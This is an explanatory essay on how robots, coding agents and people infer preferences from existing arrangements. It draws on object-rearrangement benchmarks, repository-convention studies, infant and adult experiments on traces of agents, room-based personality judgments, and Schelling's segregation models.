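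The researchers had 63 people arrange objects online in a kitchen and a living room. In each room, participants first arranged everything from scratch and then rearranged an existing layout. After each task, they said how satisfied they were and rated their agreement with twelve statements, three for each kind of reason, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". In a statistical analysis, the answers fell into four groups that broadly matched the four kinds of reason.

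Participants who rated either spatial or semantic reasons one standard deviation higher had about three times the odds of reporting a higher level of satisfaction. The odds were 1.9 times as high for habit and 1.6 times as high for common sense, though the result for common sense was not statistically significant. These figures don't show that the reasons caused the satisfaction, since someone who is pleased with a layout may agree more readily that they "had a clear spot in mind for each item".

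Fashae and colleagues suggest that people use common sense to rule out unsafe or unhygienic places, then choose among the rest for other reasons. Participants rarely mentioned common sense when explaining their choices in their own words, so it resembles the unstated preferences that Shah hoped to recover.

The four parts also overlap. Keeping mugs near the kettle is convenient as a routine and makes sense spatially, and the ratings for different parts tended to rise and fall together. A robot could learn more by seeing whether Alice moves the mugs after somebody moves the kettle. If she does move them to its new spot, she probably wanted them near the kettle. If she leaves them where they are, she may just be used to that cupboard, or it may be the only one with room for them.

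About a fifth to a third of the written explanations included considerations outside the four parts, such as looks, other people in the household, or a missing hook or socket. One participant put things on the coffee table because they didn't belong in the living room. A robot that saw only the result would infer that the participant liked having them there, which is a smaller version of the moving-boxes mistake.

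People often disagreed about where things should go. The researchers measured the overlap between two layouts as the number of placements they shared, divided by the total number of distinct placements across both. The average overlap was 0.27, which means that two people arranging ten objects would agree on roughly four. Overlap was higher in kitchens (0.33) than in living rooms (0.22). A robot that learned where to put magazines from other people's homes would therefore often put them somewhere their owner had not chosen.

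Low agreement about where an object goes can mean that people have strong but different preferences, or that they don't much care. In the first case a robot needs to learn each owner's choice, while in the second it can use any reasonable surface. Comparing finished layouts doesn't show which case applies.

Fashae and colleagues also turned the four parts into scores that a planning program could maximise, weighted by a participant's questionnaire answers. They tested it on four selected participants. The program put between 40% and 90% of the objects where the participant had put them, and did better in the kitchen. Some of its mistakes were odd, such as putting crackers in the fridge and a cushion in a decorative bowl. It's hard to say how much the stated reasons contributed, because the test had only four participants and didn't compare the program with the same program using somebody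 else's weights. Much of the program's other information came from where participants in general had put things.

### When a robot should leave something alone

Most of this research assumes that every object has a place in the room. The PARSEC workers were told to arrange only the objects they considered relevant, but the benchmark tests methods only on the objects they placed. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, add the option of leaving out objects that don't belong in the arrangement.

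The APOLLO system combines a small model with a large language model. The small model learns from a few earlier arrangements by one user in one environment, then assigns a probability to each possible surface and to "unplaced". If the two most probable options are nearly tied, the large language model decides.

On PARSEC, the small model alone scored 0.59, the same as the GPT-4-based ContextSortLM, and the full system scored 0.61. The small model learns which things this user puts together, and where, solely from five arrangements. It has none of a language model's general knowledge, which Ramachandruni and Chernova had stressed as important.

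PARSEC contains no examples of omitting objects, so Collin and Ayub had a language model generate a new dataset, APOR. It has 30 invented users with ten styles. "Exclusionist" users omit most objects, while "Cluttercore" users like dense, layered displays with as much as possible in view. The results are the average share of correct decisions.

| Method | Objects that belong somewhere | Objects to leave unplaced | All objects |
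|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Small model alone | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| APOLLO | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look. Averaged over the ten styles, about 30% of the objects a method had to decide on should stay unplaced, so a robot that never placed anything would score about 0.30 overall. That is better than ContextSortLM and not far behind APOLLO. For Exclusionist users, this robot would score about 0.72, compared with 0.77 for APOLLO.

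The dataset can't show how often real people want an object left alone, because Collin and Ayub kept only a random 40% of the objects that a language model had decided each invented user would leave alone. They did this to stop such objects from dominating the data. They also say that the data are not validated human preferences. The most useful finding is that the language-model method was better at choosing a place and the small model was better at deciding what to leave alone, which suggests that a method's score on one task is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

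A related choice is whether to move something already in the room. The decision to do nothing matters more here, because a bad placement may destroy an arrangement somebody was using.

### The cluttered desk

A cluttered desk can make perfect sense to its owner. Suppose Alice keeps a pile of ten documents on her desk, ordered by when she last used them, with the most recent on top. A visitor who checks for alphabetical order or straight edges finds neither, but the pile would look very orderly to a visitor who knew when Alice had last used each document. Ten documents can be stacked in 3,628,800 orders, and only one runs exactly from the most to the least recently used. So whether the pile has low entropy, in Shah's loose sense that few arrangements would look like it, depends on which features the observer uses.

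A photograph of the desk doesn't show when Alice used each document, so even an algorithm that learns its own features, such as Deep RLSP, couldn't learn this one from photographs alone.

Recognising the order would not be enough to show that Alice wants it either. If she puts each document on top of the pile after using it, the pile will sort itself by last use whether she cares or not. The indifferent-human baseline is therefore close to 100%, and the order is no evidence of a preference. She may still depend on it to find things, in which case a robot that alphabetised the pile would destroy an order she values but has never had to maintain.

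Other clutter takes some effort to maintain. Collin and Ayub mention people who keep things in view because they would otherwise forget them. These people have to take things out of drawers, and do so again whenever somebody else tidies up. If a robot detected the same letters repeatedly being put back on the same corner of the desk, it would have good evidence that the person wants them there, even if it couldn't infer why.

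ContextSortLM scored lowest on the Cluttercore users, placing only 20% of objects correctly. This is to be expected because it relies on a language model that presumably defaults to conventional placements, although another language model generated these users.

Tests of digital tidying raise the same question of what counts as order. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), AI agents sort 40 to 60 loose files into folders, and their score depends on how well they reconstruct the files' original hierarchy. If the original folders were organized by meeting, an agent that sorted the files by speaker would presumably lose marks, even if a user would find that more convenient. The score therefore doesn't show whether anybody wants the order that the agent recovers.

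### Conventions in code

A *codebase*, the collection of files that make up a program, is another arrangement that people build and maintain. It contains many recurring patterns, and the reasons for them are often lost. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents respond to such patterns when adding something new.

The researchers tested four agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6-Sol, on a small program for managing tasks. In one test, an agent had to add a function that returns a task with its identifier, which could be a number or a piece of text. Both versions passed the tests. When the program contained no similar functions, the agents used a number every time. The other five tests also offered two acceptable ways of writing the code, and all four agents shared a default in each.

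Zhu and colleagues then put back six existing functions, all written the opposite way from the agents' default. The agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. This shows that they can find a pattern and follow it instead of their default. It is weaker evidence that they infer preferences, because the instructions told them to follow the conventions of the existing code. The researchers also chose the patterns for the experiment, so the patterns didn't reflect what any earlier programmer cared about.

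The agents gave more weight to examples that resembled the new function. Three of the six existing functions dealt with tasks, like the new one, and three with projects. When only the three task functions used the less usual version, the agents adopted it in 96% of runs. When only the three project functions used it, they adopted it in 4%. An observer of laptops might reasonably do the same and give more weight to where Alice keeps hers than to where her neighbours keep theirs.

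Even among the task functions, where examples appeared could matter more than how many there were. In one test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single example in the function that lists tasks led to 11 adoptions in 15 runs, while two examples in the other task functions led to none. The list function may have had more influence because, like the new function, it retrieves tasks, while the other two create or change them. But the effect varied between agents, and one of the four settings tested showed no clear effect of location.

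A written rule easily overrode the pattern. All six functions used one version, but the researchers told the agent to use the other and said this instruction took precedence. Across two of the tests and two agents, 59 of 60 runs then produced working code in the requested version. When the agents were given an example of the requested version but no rule, 38 runs did. So the agents treated the existing pattern as a default that a person could change, as Shah hoped machines would treat preferences inferred from the world.

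An agent that follows patterns also has to know where each one applies. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that looks for counterexamples before it accepts a convention. In Jinja, a Python library, RepoNorm found that several functions return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. Its initial hypothesis was that every function that turns a list into a single value does this. But the function that adds numbers normally returns zero for an empty list, and the one that joins text returns an empty string.

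RepoNorm therefore narrowed the rule to functions that pick one item out of the list, such as the first or the largest. The narrower rule also makes more sense, because an empty list has a sum but no largest item. RepoNorm doesn't count the functions for the largest and smallest items as independent evidence, because both use the same shared code.

He and colleagues tested whether such rules help agents on 121 coding tasks. Without them, agents often wrote code that worked but ignored a project's norms. One agent's change to Jinja passed all 171 checks, but the agent didn't add it to the list of changes, as the project's guide for contributors requires. With RepoNorm, three models complied more often with norms that the task description didn't mention, a relative improvement of 11% to 18%. In a sample of the norms RepoNorm had collected, 86% were correct, so if an agent trusted all of them,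 about one in seven of the norms it followed would be wrong.

Part of the help comes from written guides, which a room doesn't have. A codebase also usually has a record of every change, which RepoNorm can use to check, for instance, whether programmers preserved a pattern when they moved the code. Nobody recorded the past of Alice's room, so RLSP has to reconstruct it.

### What only the owner can say

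Unstated requirements on a phone are often closer to those in a home. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's iPhone scenarios, agents had to find such requirements in the state of the device. The researchers examined 156 runs in which an agent met only some of the requirements, although it could have found the information it needed. Some agents acted without first checking the device, for example its calendar. Others switched on a feature but not the further settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

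A setting can be hard to interpret. In one scenario, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of the colleague's earbuds. The sound balance is set far to the right, so the person with the left earbud would hear very little. To pass, the agent has to send the same sound to both earbuds and move the balance to the middle.

But the user may have chosen that balance because of poor hearing in one ear. If so, the balance should go back to the right after the podcast, which the listed requirements don't include. If the user set it by accident, they may be glad to have it in the middle. The setting looks the same either way, and the agents in this test couldn't ask which it was.

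*iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, treats asking the user questions as part of the task. It distinguishes information that an agent can recover from the user's past behaviour from information that only the user can provide, and it assesses whether the agent's questions were necessary. If the history showed that the user had kept the balance setting to the right for two years, the agent wouldn't need to ask. If the setting had changed only that morning, a short question would be better than a guess.

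## What people infer from a room or an arrangement

Visitors to a stranger's home can't ask about every object, yet they usually leave the place much as they found it. In an article on Deep RLSP, Lindner and Shah describe such a visitor, who walks into a room, sees an elaborate house of cards and immediately becomes more careful.

Lindner and Shah think the visitor knows not to knock down the giant house of cards by realising that the cards can't have stacked themselves, and that somebody put a lot of effort into them and wouldn't have done so without really caring about the result. Lindner and Shah rule out experience as the explanation, since the visitor has presumably never seen anything like it, and evolution, since hunter-gatherers didn't come across giant houses of cards.

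Lindner and Shah add in a footnote that some visitors may want to knock the cards down straight away. Even those visitors know it would count as destruction. So people can recognise what somebody else cares about without caring about it themselves, and Shah hoped a machine could do the same.

Lindner and Shah may be too quick to rule out experience. Most visitors have handled playing cards and know how easily they slide, and most learned as children not to touch other people's things, so good manners alone would make them careful. Putting a loose heap of cards on the floor of the same room could separate the two explanations. Visitors who take as much care over the heap as over the card house are probably following a rule about other people's property, while those who protect only the card house are responding to the work that went into it.

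A visitor also can't tell from the effort what the builder wants to happen next. Someone who has spent all day standing dominoes in a line wants them to fall, but not because a visitor tripped over them. The visitor should keep clear of the dominoes as well as the cards, and can do so even with a mistaken idea of the builder's plans.

Psychologists have run experiments on parts of the reasoning illustrated by the visitor and the house of cards. *Traces of Our Past*, a review by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), divides this reasoning into noticing that somebody has been there, reconstructing what they did, and explaining why they did it. In most of these experiments, explaining why means identifying what the person was trying to do at the time, which doesn't establish whether they would mind losing the result.

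### Neat piles and rolling balls

Shah's intuition that a human is probably responsible for surprising order seems to appear very early in life. George Newman, then at Yale, and his colleagues first studied it in children aged four to six. Scientific American's *"Natural Theologians" Are God's Psychoanalysts* describes one task, in which a boy called Billy leaves some objects behind and either his older sister Julie or the wind changes them. The children then chose the picture that looked most like the result. Those who heard about the wind always pointed to a messy pile, while those who heard about Julie pointed to a messy pile and a neat one about equally often.

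The children could hardly explain their choices. Newman said in Yale Scientific's *Through the Eyes of Children* that their reasons were circular and mostly described the piles. He began to wonder whether children might have the idea before they can put it into words.

In 2010 Newman, Frank Keil, Valerie Kuhlmeier and Karen Wynn reported three experiments with infants, who showed the same pattern by the age of 12 months. The infants saw some blocks, and then a curtain hid them. A ball went behind the curtain, and afterwards the blocks were either neater or messier. In some trials the ball was ordinary, and in others it had eyes, which made it look able to act on purpose.

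Infants can't point to the more likely picture, so the researchers timed how long the infants looked at each result. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them. When an ordinary ball seemed to have tidied the blocks, the infants looked significantly longer than when it seemed to have scattered them. When the ball had eyes, they looked about equally long at both results. Later trials gave the same pattern with a human hand in place of the ball with eyes and a robotic hand in place of the ordinary ball.

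Looking time is an indirect measure, since infants might look longer at neat blocks just because they like them. The trials with the eyed ball make this less likely, because a liking for neat blocks should have shown up there too. But the equal looking in those trials also means that the infants didn't particularly expect an agent to tidy up, and were surprised only when an object did.

That surprise is enough for an observer to infer from order that a person was there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Julie leaves a neat pile half the time and the wind does so 1% of the time. A neat pile is then 50 times as likely if Julie caused the change as if the wind did. Even if the wind causes 95% of the changes in Billy's room, an observer who finds a neat pile should be about 72% confident that Julie made it. If Julie always left neat piles, that confidence would rise only to about 84%. The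 inference depends more on how rarely the wind makes a neat pile than on how tidy Julie is.

A messy pile would lower the observer's confidence that Julie made it from 5% to about 3%. The drop is small because she also makes messes and was already an unlikely cause.

The infants' reactions don't show that they reason like this. By 12 months, most of them have probably seen many hands put toys away and very few robotic ones, so they may just associate hands with tidiness. An experiment with adults offers a way to tell association from reasoning about causes. As Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report, Schachner and Kim found in 2018 that people no longer infer an agent from order, or even infer the opposite, if a force such as gravity could have produced the order.

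The same arithmetic explains the reversal. Marbles on a grooved, tilted tray might roll into a neat row every time, whereas a person playing with them might leave one only half the time. A neat row is then twice as probable if nobody touched the marbles. Someone who merely associated order with people would instead take the row as evidence that a person had touched them.

Perfect order may not be the best sign of a person. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe experiments in which people searched for block towers and found those with small, humanlike errors faster than perfectly aligned ones. People are also more likely to believe a perfect object came from a factory. So a slightly crooked row of glasses could suggest a person more strongly than an exact one. Shah's remark about low entropy doesn't account for this.

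Besides Newman's experiments, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner cite a 2013 study by Ma and Xu as evidence that infants link agents with order. *Sounds of Hidden Agents* (2025) reports that four-year-olds used the orderliness of music to infer that somebody was making it. Nobody has yet tested whether infants do too.

### A pile of cookie crumbs

Knowing that somebody has been in a room is of limited use without some idea of what they were doing. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) gives the example of an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a mobile phone. A visitor might infer that the receptionist is restless, has little to do and will be back soon.

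The experiments used much simpler scenes. Each was a plan of a room on a 7 by 7 grid, with up to three doors and a coloured goal in three of the corners. Some rooms had inner walls. A pile of cookie crumbs on one square showed that somebody had passed through. Forty people in the United States were told that this person was equally likely to have used any door and had gone directly to one of the goals. They looked at 23 such plans and used sliders to rate how likely each goal and each door was.

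The researchers compared the answers with a model that reconstructs the person's route:

p(d, g | s) ∝ p(d, g) Σ p(s | t) p(t | d, g)

Here s is the scene, d a door, g a goal and t a path, and the sum runs over all possible paths. The term p(t | d, g) is the probability that somebody walking from door d to goal g takes path t. The model assumes that people hardly ever take detours and choose about equally among the shortest routes. The term p(s | t) is the probability that somebody on path t leaves the crumbs where they are. It is 0 if the path misses the square with the crumbs. Otherwise it is 1 divided by the length of the path, because the person is equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere along it.

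Suppose there is one door and three goals, all equally likely at the start. The only shortest path to goal A is 4 steps long and crosses the crumbs. Goal C is 8 steps away by three equally short routes, one of which crosses the crumbs. No short route to goal B crosses them. The probability of finding the crumbs there is then 1/4 if the person was heading for A and 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 if the person was heading for C. The model therefore gives A a probability of about 86%, C about 14% and B almost zero.

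The participants' average answers correlated at 0.94 with the model's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The fit was almost as good for doors (0.92) as for goals (0.95). The participants were also unsure in the same places as the model. Lopez-Brau and colleagues trained a statistical model on superficial features of the plans, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, and its predictions reached a correlation of only 0.49. They had designed the plans so that simple rules would fail. For example, the goal nearest the crumbs wasn't always the right answer.

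Like RLSP, the model adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that fit the scene and assumes that people mostly act efficiently. Both also start with a short list of things the person might want, whereas real visitors have no such list. Lopez-Brau and colleagues gave their participants three corners to choose from, and Shah and colleagues gave RLSP a handful of features. Unlike RLSP, the crumb model doesn't assume that a person's plans end with the observed scene, because it allows for crumbs dropped at any point on the way.

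A more important difference is that Alice might care about the vase in her room, while the person in the crumb experiment presumably doesn't care about the crumbs. RLSP uses the vase's condition to infer whether Alice cares about it. The crumbs pass the no-human test in Shah's heuristic, because they wouldn't be on the floor without people. But they are useful only because they show where somebody walked, and no participant had to decide whether anybody wanted them there.

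### How much the fit shows

Nobody actually walked through these rooms, so there was no true route to check the answers against. But the model's answers are approximately correct under the rules set by the instructions, so the result shows that a group of people, taken together, can reason quite well from a very small trace.

A match between the model and participants' average answer is less informative about individuals. When the model gives two goals 50% each, the average would match whether every participant was undecided or half were sure of one goal and half were sure of the other. The difference would matter in a household, because a confident visitor with the wrong idea is more likely to do damage than an undecided one.

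In a second experiment, 40 other people drew the path they thought the person had taken. Their drawings were on average about 17,000 times more probable under the model than under one that chose almost every step at random. That is a very weak test, because nearly any sensible route would fit the model better than random steps. The match with the first experiment is better evidence. The share of paths that ended at each goal or started at each door correlated at 0.89 with the earlier participants' slider answers.

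Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that each person had several possible paths in mind and drew one, with a greater chance of choosing a likelier path. But people who each saw only one possible path, and disagreed about which, could have produced the same collection of drawings. Asking each person to draw several paths for the same room would help distinguish these explanations.

The third experiment is closer to a shared home. Forty participants judged from two piles of crumbs whether one person or two had been in the room. The model compares how easily a single path could explain both piles with how easily two separate paths could. Its correlation with the participants' answers was 0.76, compared with 0.19 for the superficial features. The 0.76 figure is uncertain because there were only 15 plans (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). The participants departed most from the model when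 one answer was only somewhat more likely than the other, which is probably common in real rooms.

*What happened here?* (Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, 2021) found that children use their understanding of how objects behave to infer actions from indirect evidence. If somebody lifts an upside-down cup full of rice and puts it down elsewhere, some grains will probably stay behind, but a cup holding a few large stones can be moved without leaving anything. A child who knows this can infer from a clean table that the cup of rice probably hasn't moved, but can't infer much about the cup of stones.

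Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe another study, in which children looked at a dresser with some drawers open and others closed. The children used the pattern to judge whether somebody had been looking for something or just playing, and how well that person knew where the object was. Here too the open drawers were probably a by-product, since the person wanted something inside and may not have cared whether the drawers were left open.

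### Two matching tracks

People can also tell when a repeated arrangement has a single origin. In studies that Jara-Ettinger and Schachner review, adults and children looked at pairs of designs, such as two tracks of the same shape, and judged whether one builder had copied the other. They suspected copying more when identical tracks shared a needless bend than when the bend was the best way around an obstacle, so they weren't judging by similarity alone.

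In a made-up example, 80% of builders would choose the efficient bend by themselves and 2% would choose the needless one. If the second builder copied the first, a match is only 1.25 times more probable for the efficient bend, but 50 times more probable for the needless one.

An observer who counts glasses could check whether the cases are independent by looking for unusual details they share. Upright glasses in a hundred restaurants don't show whether the restaurants follow the same manual, because most restaurants would have upright glasses anyway. If every glass also stands on the left-hand corner of a napkin, a shared manual becomes a much better explanation.

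Copying an arrangement can still show that the copier wants it. Someone may build a needless bend into a track because they admired it on another one, or because they assumed it had a purpose. The shared bend shows where the idea came from, but not why they copied it.

### Strangers in bedrooms and offices

Accuracy is easier to judge in real rooms, because their occupants can describe themselves. In a 2002 study, Samuel Gosling, Sei Jin Ko, Thomas Mannarelli and Margaret Morris had eight observers look at 94 offices and seven look at 83 bedrooms. The observers rated the occupants' personalities on five broad traits without meeting them. Gosling and colleagues compared these ratings with what the occupants and people who knew them had said.

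The observers did best on openness, which includes curiosity and interest in new ideas. Their ratings correlated with the occupants' actual scores at 0.65 for bedrooms and 0.46 for offices. They did worst on agreeableness, which includes kindness and cooperativeness, with correlations of 0.20 for bedrooms and about zero for offices. Kindness to colleagues leaves less visible evidence on a desk than an interest in new ideas, which can show in a shelf of unusual books.

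Ratings of conscientiousness, which includes being organised and reliable, correlated with occupants' actual conscientiousness at only 0.33 for bedrooms and 0.24 for offices. Even the higher correlation means that the ratings could account for only about 11% of the differences between occupants (0.33 squared). Lindner and Shah's example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, suggests one reason tidiness can mislead.

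Some of the accuracy also came from stereotypes. Observers could often guess an occupant's sex or race from the room, then rate the person according to their beliefs about people of that sex or race. So a correct rating doesn't always mean the observer read the arrangement itself correctly.

People may also judge a room without reconstructing its past. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that someone who sees a messy room may call its owner disorganised without picturing anything the owner did. They leave open how far such quick associations and the slower reasoning about past actions belong to one system. The crumb model's good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that people use the same method in a real bedroom.

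*Expression of personality and relationship quality in couples' homes*, a 2014 dissertation, cites Gosling's work in describing how people use rooms to broadcast information about themselves and to influence their own thoughts and feelings, and how they unintentionally leave traces of their daily behaviour. A poster facing the door might broadcast something about the occupant, a family photograph beside the bed influence the occupant's feelings, and a path worn into the carpet be an unintended trace.

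A poster, a photograph and a worn carpet can all help a stranger judge the personality of a room's occupant. But the occupant chose the poster and the photograph, and probably never wanted the carpet to be worn. An observer could judge the occupant's openness or conscientiousness accurately without being able to tell which of these things the occupant would like to keep.

The dissertation also notes that the earlier work covered spaces with a single occupant. When two people share a home, the observer has to work out whose traits a room shows. A machine inferring preferences from the room would have the same problem, and it would be harder if the couple had compromised on an arrangement that neither would have chosen alone.

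### What the owner would mind losing

The experiments give good evidence that people notice when somebody has acted on their surroundings, and fairly good evidence that people can infer a simple goal, at least when they know the possible goals. The visitor who protects the house of cards also needs to know that the builder values it, and none of these experiments measured that directly.

Lindner and Shah rely on effort as a clue, and children can use part of it. Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which preschool children could judge which kinds of block tower take more effort to build. But the children judged only the work itself and didn't have to say which tower its builder would be more upset to lose.

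Effort can also be a poor measure of how much somebody cares. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe how people put a small object on a chair to claim it. Placing the object takes a second and anybody could move it, but other people usually leave it alone because they infer that somebody put it there on purpose. By contrast, somebody may work for an hour to open a parcel and not care what happens to the torn box.

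The object on the chair works because its owner expects other people to understand it. It is more like a message than a trace such as crumbs or open drawers. A visitor who leaves it alone has inferred a real preference from the state of the world, but the owner had, in effect, already stated it. Evidence that people understand such signals doesn't show that they can recognise preferences nobody thought to signal, which Shah wanted machines to learn.

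A more direct test would ask each owner to choose the ten things in a room that they would most mind a guest moving, and then ask strangers to guess them. In a room with 100 objects, a stranger who picked ten at random would get one right on average. A stranger who got five right would know something about the owner's preferences.

A second group of strangers would have to guess from a plain list of the same 100 objects. They might do nearly as well, because most people know that a family photograph matters more than a biro. Only the difference between the two groups would measure what people learn from the room's arrangement.

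## Segregated neighbourhoods: patterns people produce without wanting them

In the United States, black and white residents have long lived largely in separate neighbourhoods. Unlike a vase, this pattern has no owner who could be asked whether it matters. It recurs from city to city, would not exist without people, and lasts because people keep deciding where to live. By Shah's heuristic, it is likely to be something people care about.

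In *Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1969) asked how much a pattern of segregation can show about what individuals want, how strongly they want it, and how free they are to act on it. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) answered that one usually can't infer individual motives from the overall pattern.

### Seventy people in a line

Schelling used random digits to arrange 35 stars and 35 zeros in a line, each standing for a person. Each person wants at least half of their neighbours, counted as the four nearest people on either side, to be of their own kind. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this demand, and the others shift along to make room. Nobody tries to predict what the others will do.

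At the start, 26 of the 70 people were dissatisfied. After they had taken their turns, from left to right, eight others had become dissatisfied because of the moves. Once those eight had taken their turns, everyone was content. The line now consisted of six solid clusters of 6 to 16 people each. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours were of the same kind, although nobody had asked for more than 50%, and 30 people had no neighbours of the other kind. A line in which stars and zeros alternated would also have satisfied everyone.

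A smaller version is easy to follow by hand. Six A families and six B families live in twelve houses around a ring road. Each family wants at least two of its four nearest neighbours, two on each side, to be from its own group. Dissatisfied families take turns moving, starting from the first house and going clockwise, and any family that becomes dissatisfied during a round waits for the next one. Each moves to the nearest suitable place, going clockwise if two are equally near. Alternating A and B families would satisfy everyone, but in the starting arrangement one pair of neighbours has swapped places.

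| Step | Arrangement around the ring | Dissatisfied families | Neighbours from own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A A B B A B A B | 4 | 42% |
| A B family moves past two houses | A B A A A B B B A B A B | 2 | 50% |
| An A family moves past two houses | A B A A A B B B B A A B | 3 | 50% |
| A B family moves past three houses | A A A A B B B B B A A B | 2 | 58% |
| An A family changes places with another A family | A A A A B B B B B A A B | 2 | 58% |
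| A B family moves past two houses | A A A A B B B B B B A A | 0 | 75% |

Five moves have divided the road into two solid blocks, since the last two A families are next to the first four. Each move satisfied the family that made it, but some took away a neighbour that another family needed.

Schelling got similar results on a board of 208 squares, about a third of them empty, where each person's neighbours were those on the eight surrounding squares. When everyone wanted at least half their neighbours to be like themselves, the average share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four-fifths. When people wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, Schelling found only slight segregation.

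He also studied a single neighbourhood with a fixed boundary, whose residents care about its overall mix. In one example, 100 white and 50 black people would like to live there. Their tolerance varies, and the median person in each group will accept equal numbers. If the 25 most tolerant people from each group live there, all 50 are content. But many white people outside would be content there too, so another moves in. White residents are now in the majority, and the least tolerant black resident leaves. That makes the neighbourhood more attractive to white outsiders and less attractive to the remaining black residents, and the process continues until every resident is white.

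Schelling pointed out that the same calculation applies even if people actively prefer mixed neighbourhoods, as long as they won't accept being in too small a minority. A neighbourhood can therefore become segregated even if all its residents like the mix it starts with.

### What a single planner would have wanted

Suppose an observer assumes, as RLSP would, that a single planner assigned the twelve houses on the ring road. Only 12 of the 924 ways to divide the houses between six A and six B families produce two solid blocks. A planner who didn't care about separation would therefore produce two blocks 1.3% of the time, while one who wanted as much separation as possible would always do so. The likelihood ratio is 77 in favour of the planner who wants separation. A second ring road with the same pattern would raise it to almost 6,000.

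No family on the road chose this arrangement or has the preference that the observer inferred from it. A robot that acted on that preference might discourage a B family from buying a house among A families.

The indifferent-human baseline doesn't stop an observer from mistaking a preference about nearby neighbours for one about the whole road. Families who didn't care about their neighbours would have stayed where they were, so the blocks are good evidence that families care about something. What they care about is having two out of four neighbours from their own group.

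Even an observer who knows that many people made the pattern may not be able to tell what they wanted. Schelling challenged his readers to guess the preferences behind one of his boards, on which just over 75% of neighbours were alike and 38% of people had no neighbours of the other kind. These people wanted three neighbours of their own kind and didn't mind who or what filled the other five squares, but the board looked much like one whose people had all refused to be outnumbered.

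Some preferences do produce recognisable patterns. When people in Schelling's model had an upper as well as a lower limit on how many neighbours they wanted from their own group, the smaller group often spread out in lines, and empty patches formed inside areas where one group had been dense. A map of where people live can therefore rule out some explanations but still be consistent with several very different ones.

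This result is fairly general. Berg, Hoffrage and Abramczuk (2010), in *Fast Acceptance by Common Experience*, note that most later versions of the model also produce clusters of people who had no wish to be separated. Vinković and Kirman (2006), in *A physical analogue of the Schelling model*, replaced people's satisfaction with the internal energy of particles and still got segregated areas, which can behave like drops of liquid held together by a kind of surface tension.

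Traffic jams, a more familiar case, recur every weekday and would not exist without drivers, but almost nobody wants them. Schelling mentions a new turnpike that may be worth building only if something limits its traffic, because otherwise drivers keep switching to it until it is no better than the old roads. Each driver has a good reason to switch. An observer can infer from the resulting queue where people want to go, but not that they want to queue.

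### Preferences, discrimination and income in real cities

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city, but it doesn't establish whether they did so in the United States. He deliberately left out two other causes of segregation, organised discrimination and the sorting of rich and poor into different areas. He conceded that the individual preferences he studied might matter less than either.

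Because race and income are correlated in the United States, Schelling expected that even people who ignored race would not end up evenly mixed. An observer who assumes that people indifferent to race would be evenly mixed will therefore mistake some effects of house prices for racial preferences.

Surveys give more direct evidence of what people want. *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* (Clark and Fossett, 2008) reviews several. In Los Angeles, researchers asked people to show their ideal neighbourhood by filling in a map of 15 homes, with their own in the middle. Few people chose complete separation. Most wanted a majority or near-majority of the eight nearest homes to be from their own group. Among black respondents, 60% wanted at least three of the eight to be from their own group, compared with 66% of Hispanic, 72% of white and 75% of Asian respondents.

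These preferences are about as mild as those in Schelling's model, but they are still hard to satisfy together. If everyone wants to be in a local majority, no mixed neighbourhood can please them all. Even a wish for equal numbers can segregate a city where one group is small. Suppose 10% of residents are black and all of them live in neighbourhoods that are half black and half white. Those neighbourhoods hold 20% of the population, so the other 80% have no black neighbours.

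An older survey in Detroit found stronger preferences. Black residents generally preferred an even mix, but white residents generally preferred neighbourhoods that were almost entirely white. So many white residents did want something close to segregation, at least for their own neighbourhood.

None of this shows how much of the segregation in real cities was caused by preferences. According to Clark and Fossett, neither researchers who emphasise preferences nor those who emphasise discrimination have been able to measure the effects there, because nobody can run the necessary experiment. Clark and Fossett argue only that preferences could plausibly create and sustain a lot of segregation without discrimination.

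In *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (2025), Davis, Easton and Thies tested Schelling's two models against census data from more than 100 American metropolitan areas between 1970 and 2000. The data strongly favoured the model in which people care about the mix in nearby districts as well as in their own small district, as on Schelling's board. That model predicts large clusters of districts with similar residents, with most change happening at the clusters' edges. If people cared only about their own district, districts with similar residents would be next to one another only by chance.

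The same data make sudden "tipping" look less important. An influential 2008 study by Card and colleagues reported that a district's white population growth dropped sharply once its minority share passed a certain point. In Chicago in the 1970s, that point was estimated at 5.7% and the drop at roughly 30 percentage points. Davis and colleagues found that much of the effect across the country came from white households moving into distant suburbs, not out of mixed districts. In urban districts far from minority clusters, they detected no tipping in the first two decades and only a little in the third. Near the clusters, tipping averaged about 5%, although large white departures were most common there.

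Both models that Davis and colleagues compared attribute segregation to racial preferences, so their test can't show how much of it discrimination caused. Change at the edges of clusters might also have other explanations. Schelling suggested that lenders and estate agents who refuse to deal with black buyers in all-white areas may relax once a few have moved into one neighbourhood, which then attracts the buyers they turned away elsewhere.

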